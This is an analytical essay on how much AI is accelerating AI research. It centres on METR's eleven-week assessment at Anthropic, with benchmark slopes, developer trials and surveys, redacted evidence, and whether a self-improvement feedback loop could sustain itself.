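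The eightfold increase in code could mean a modest or a large gain in research output, depending on how easily code can replace other work. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the output of both, so most of the extra code would be surplus. But engineers can use code in place of other work, such as by testing ten ideas instead of thinking carefully about which one to test. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

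### Asking people and timing them

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so asking researchers is not a reliable alternative. In a 2025 trial by METR, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

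Those models are long out of date. In its February progress report, METR (2026) summarised newer data from an attempt to repeat the experiment in late 2025. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so leaving them out would make the measured speedup too small. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Randomised trials are normally the best way to measure such an effect, but they are hard to run once people depend on the tool being tested.

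Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the earlier one. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, which argued that the danger from automated research was low. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could influence the answers. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace researchers completely.

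METR also runs surveys, which it considers flawed but useful alongside other evidence. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more valuable their output was. The two can differ a lot, because someone who writes programs in half the time may spend the time saved on programs of little value.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

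The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research overall comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached that threshold, and invited METR to examine the claim.

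METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did about as much work as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficiency had changed in pretraining and RL. It also saw figures for training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents, along with internal surveys and documents on research that models had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, but METR got most of what it asked for.

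The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Since then, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The recent slope depends partly on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than anything the public has seen. Thezvi adds that, based on the released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

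| Estimate | How many times as fast as before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, using Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

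The figure for all developers fits the main result least well. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, part of the acceleration would come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

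The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. An index weighted towards programming would rise faster if models have improved most at programming. It would also be more relevant to judging whether AI can speed up AI research, because so much of that research is programming.

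METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to messier work. But METR also thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has at times lagged behind models' real-world effects. The staff who worked on the study disagreed among themselves, though most settled on a figure of about two.

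### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but its growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

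METR had not expected this. It reasoned that, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, a company could hardly accelerate without a remarkable increase in some other input (the passage appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

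If half of the earlier progress came from compute, as Forethought assumes, and compute's contribution continued at its old pace, then methods must have improved three times as fast for the overall pace to double. That would take roughly three times the research effort if λ is 1, and nine times if λ is 0.5.

Anthropic's staff do report gains of that size. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

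METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and one person's speed can differ from the company's. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, which is another reason to doubt the polls. But if returns diminish strongly, a large gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real.

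The interviews suggest that people still run the research and use models mainly as assistants, though METR found signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

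METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Even if the finding is right, it has little bearing on the shortages that other researchers expect, because most of them come later. Shortages of text and of chips worldwide are both forecast for about 2028, while METR's 12 months end in the autumn of 2027.

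### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the removed material. It admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

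The missing evidence matters more for judging the cause of the acceleration than its size. Other evaluators can test whether Anthropic's released models improve at the rate METR describes, but they can't determine how much of the improvement came from using AI. METR says that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled this either.

In a second study published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for doubling the pace. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report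 was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference affects what Anthropic has to do under its own policy, but it matters very little for the pace of AI progress, for which METR's uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3. A company's public summary can also sound firmer than its private analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

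McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stood against the threshold. On 10 November the company briefly addressed the threshold in the documents for its stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic now says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The claim in the filing is therefore a forecast, and adds little evidence to METR's.

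### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Naam argues that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that means each gain now provides 10% to 20% of what the next one requires, the formula above implies that AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. This is close to what Greenblatt expected.

METR's figures point to a stronger loop, though its range is wide enough to include Naam's. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then a company moving twice as fast as before would be moving 1.2 times as fast without AI. The formula then gives the share of the cost that each gain repays:

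| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace without AI's contribution | Share of the extra cost repaid | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 18% | 5.4 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 53% | 1.9 times |

These rough figures assume that the loop has settled into a steady pace, which it probably hasn't. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, and a change like that can speed up progress just once. Under the law of motion, a single jump in research effort raises growth only temporarily. One year of data is too little to tell such a jump from the start of a lasting acceleration.

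The November study weakens one of the main reasons for doubting the loop, which is that AI had not visibly sped up research inside the companies building it. Naam's argument relies on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where models manage much shorter tasks than METR's charts suggest. METR has now measured an acceleration at a third company, including its unreleased models. But it used well-specified tasks, so Naam could still be right that models are much less useful for the messy parts of research. If those parts limit the pace, people will hold research back more and more as AI takes over the rest.

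The study has less bearing on the separate bottlenecks that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes. METR foresaw no shortage of compute for training or experiments in the coming year, but its list of possible bottlenecks omits inference. Inference may be the tightest bottleneck, because research agents need the same scarce chips as Anthropic's paying customers.

The study also does not show that AI systems doing research can replace growth in compute. Anthropic accelerated while its compute was growing about fourfold a year, and METR ruled out only an increase in that growth rate. If spending levels off after 2028, researchers will find out how much of the acceleration continues with fewer new chips. Chip designers never learned how far better software alone could sustain Moore's law, because their industry kept adding people and money for as long as the law held.
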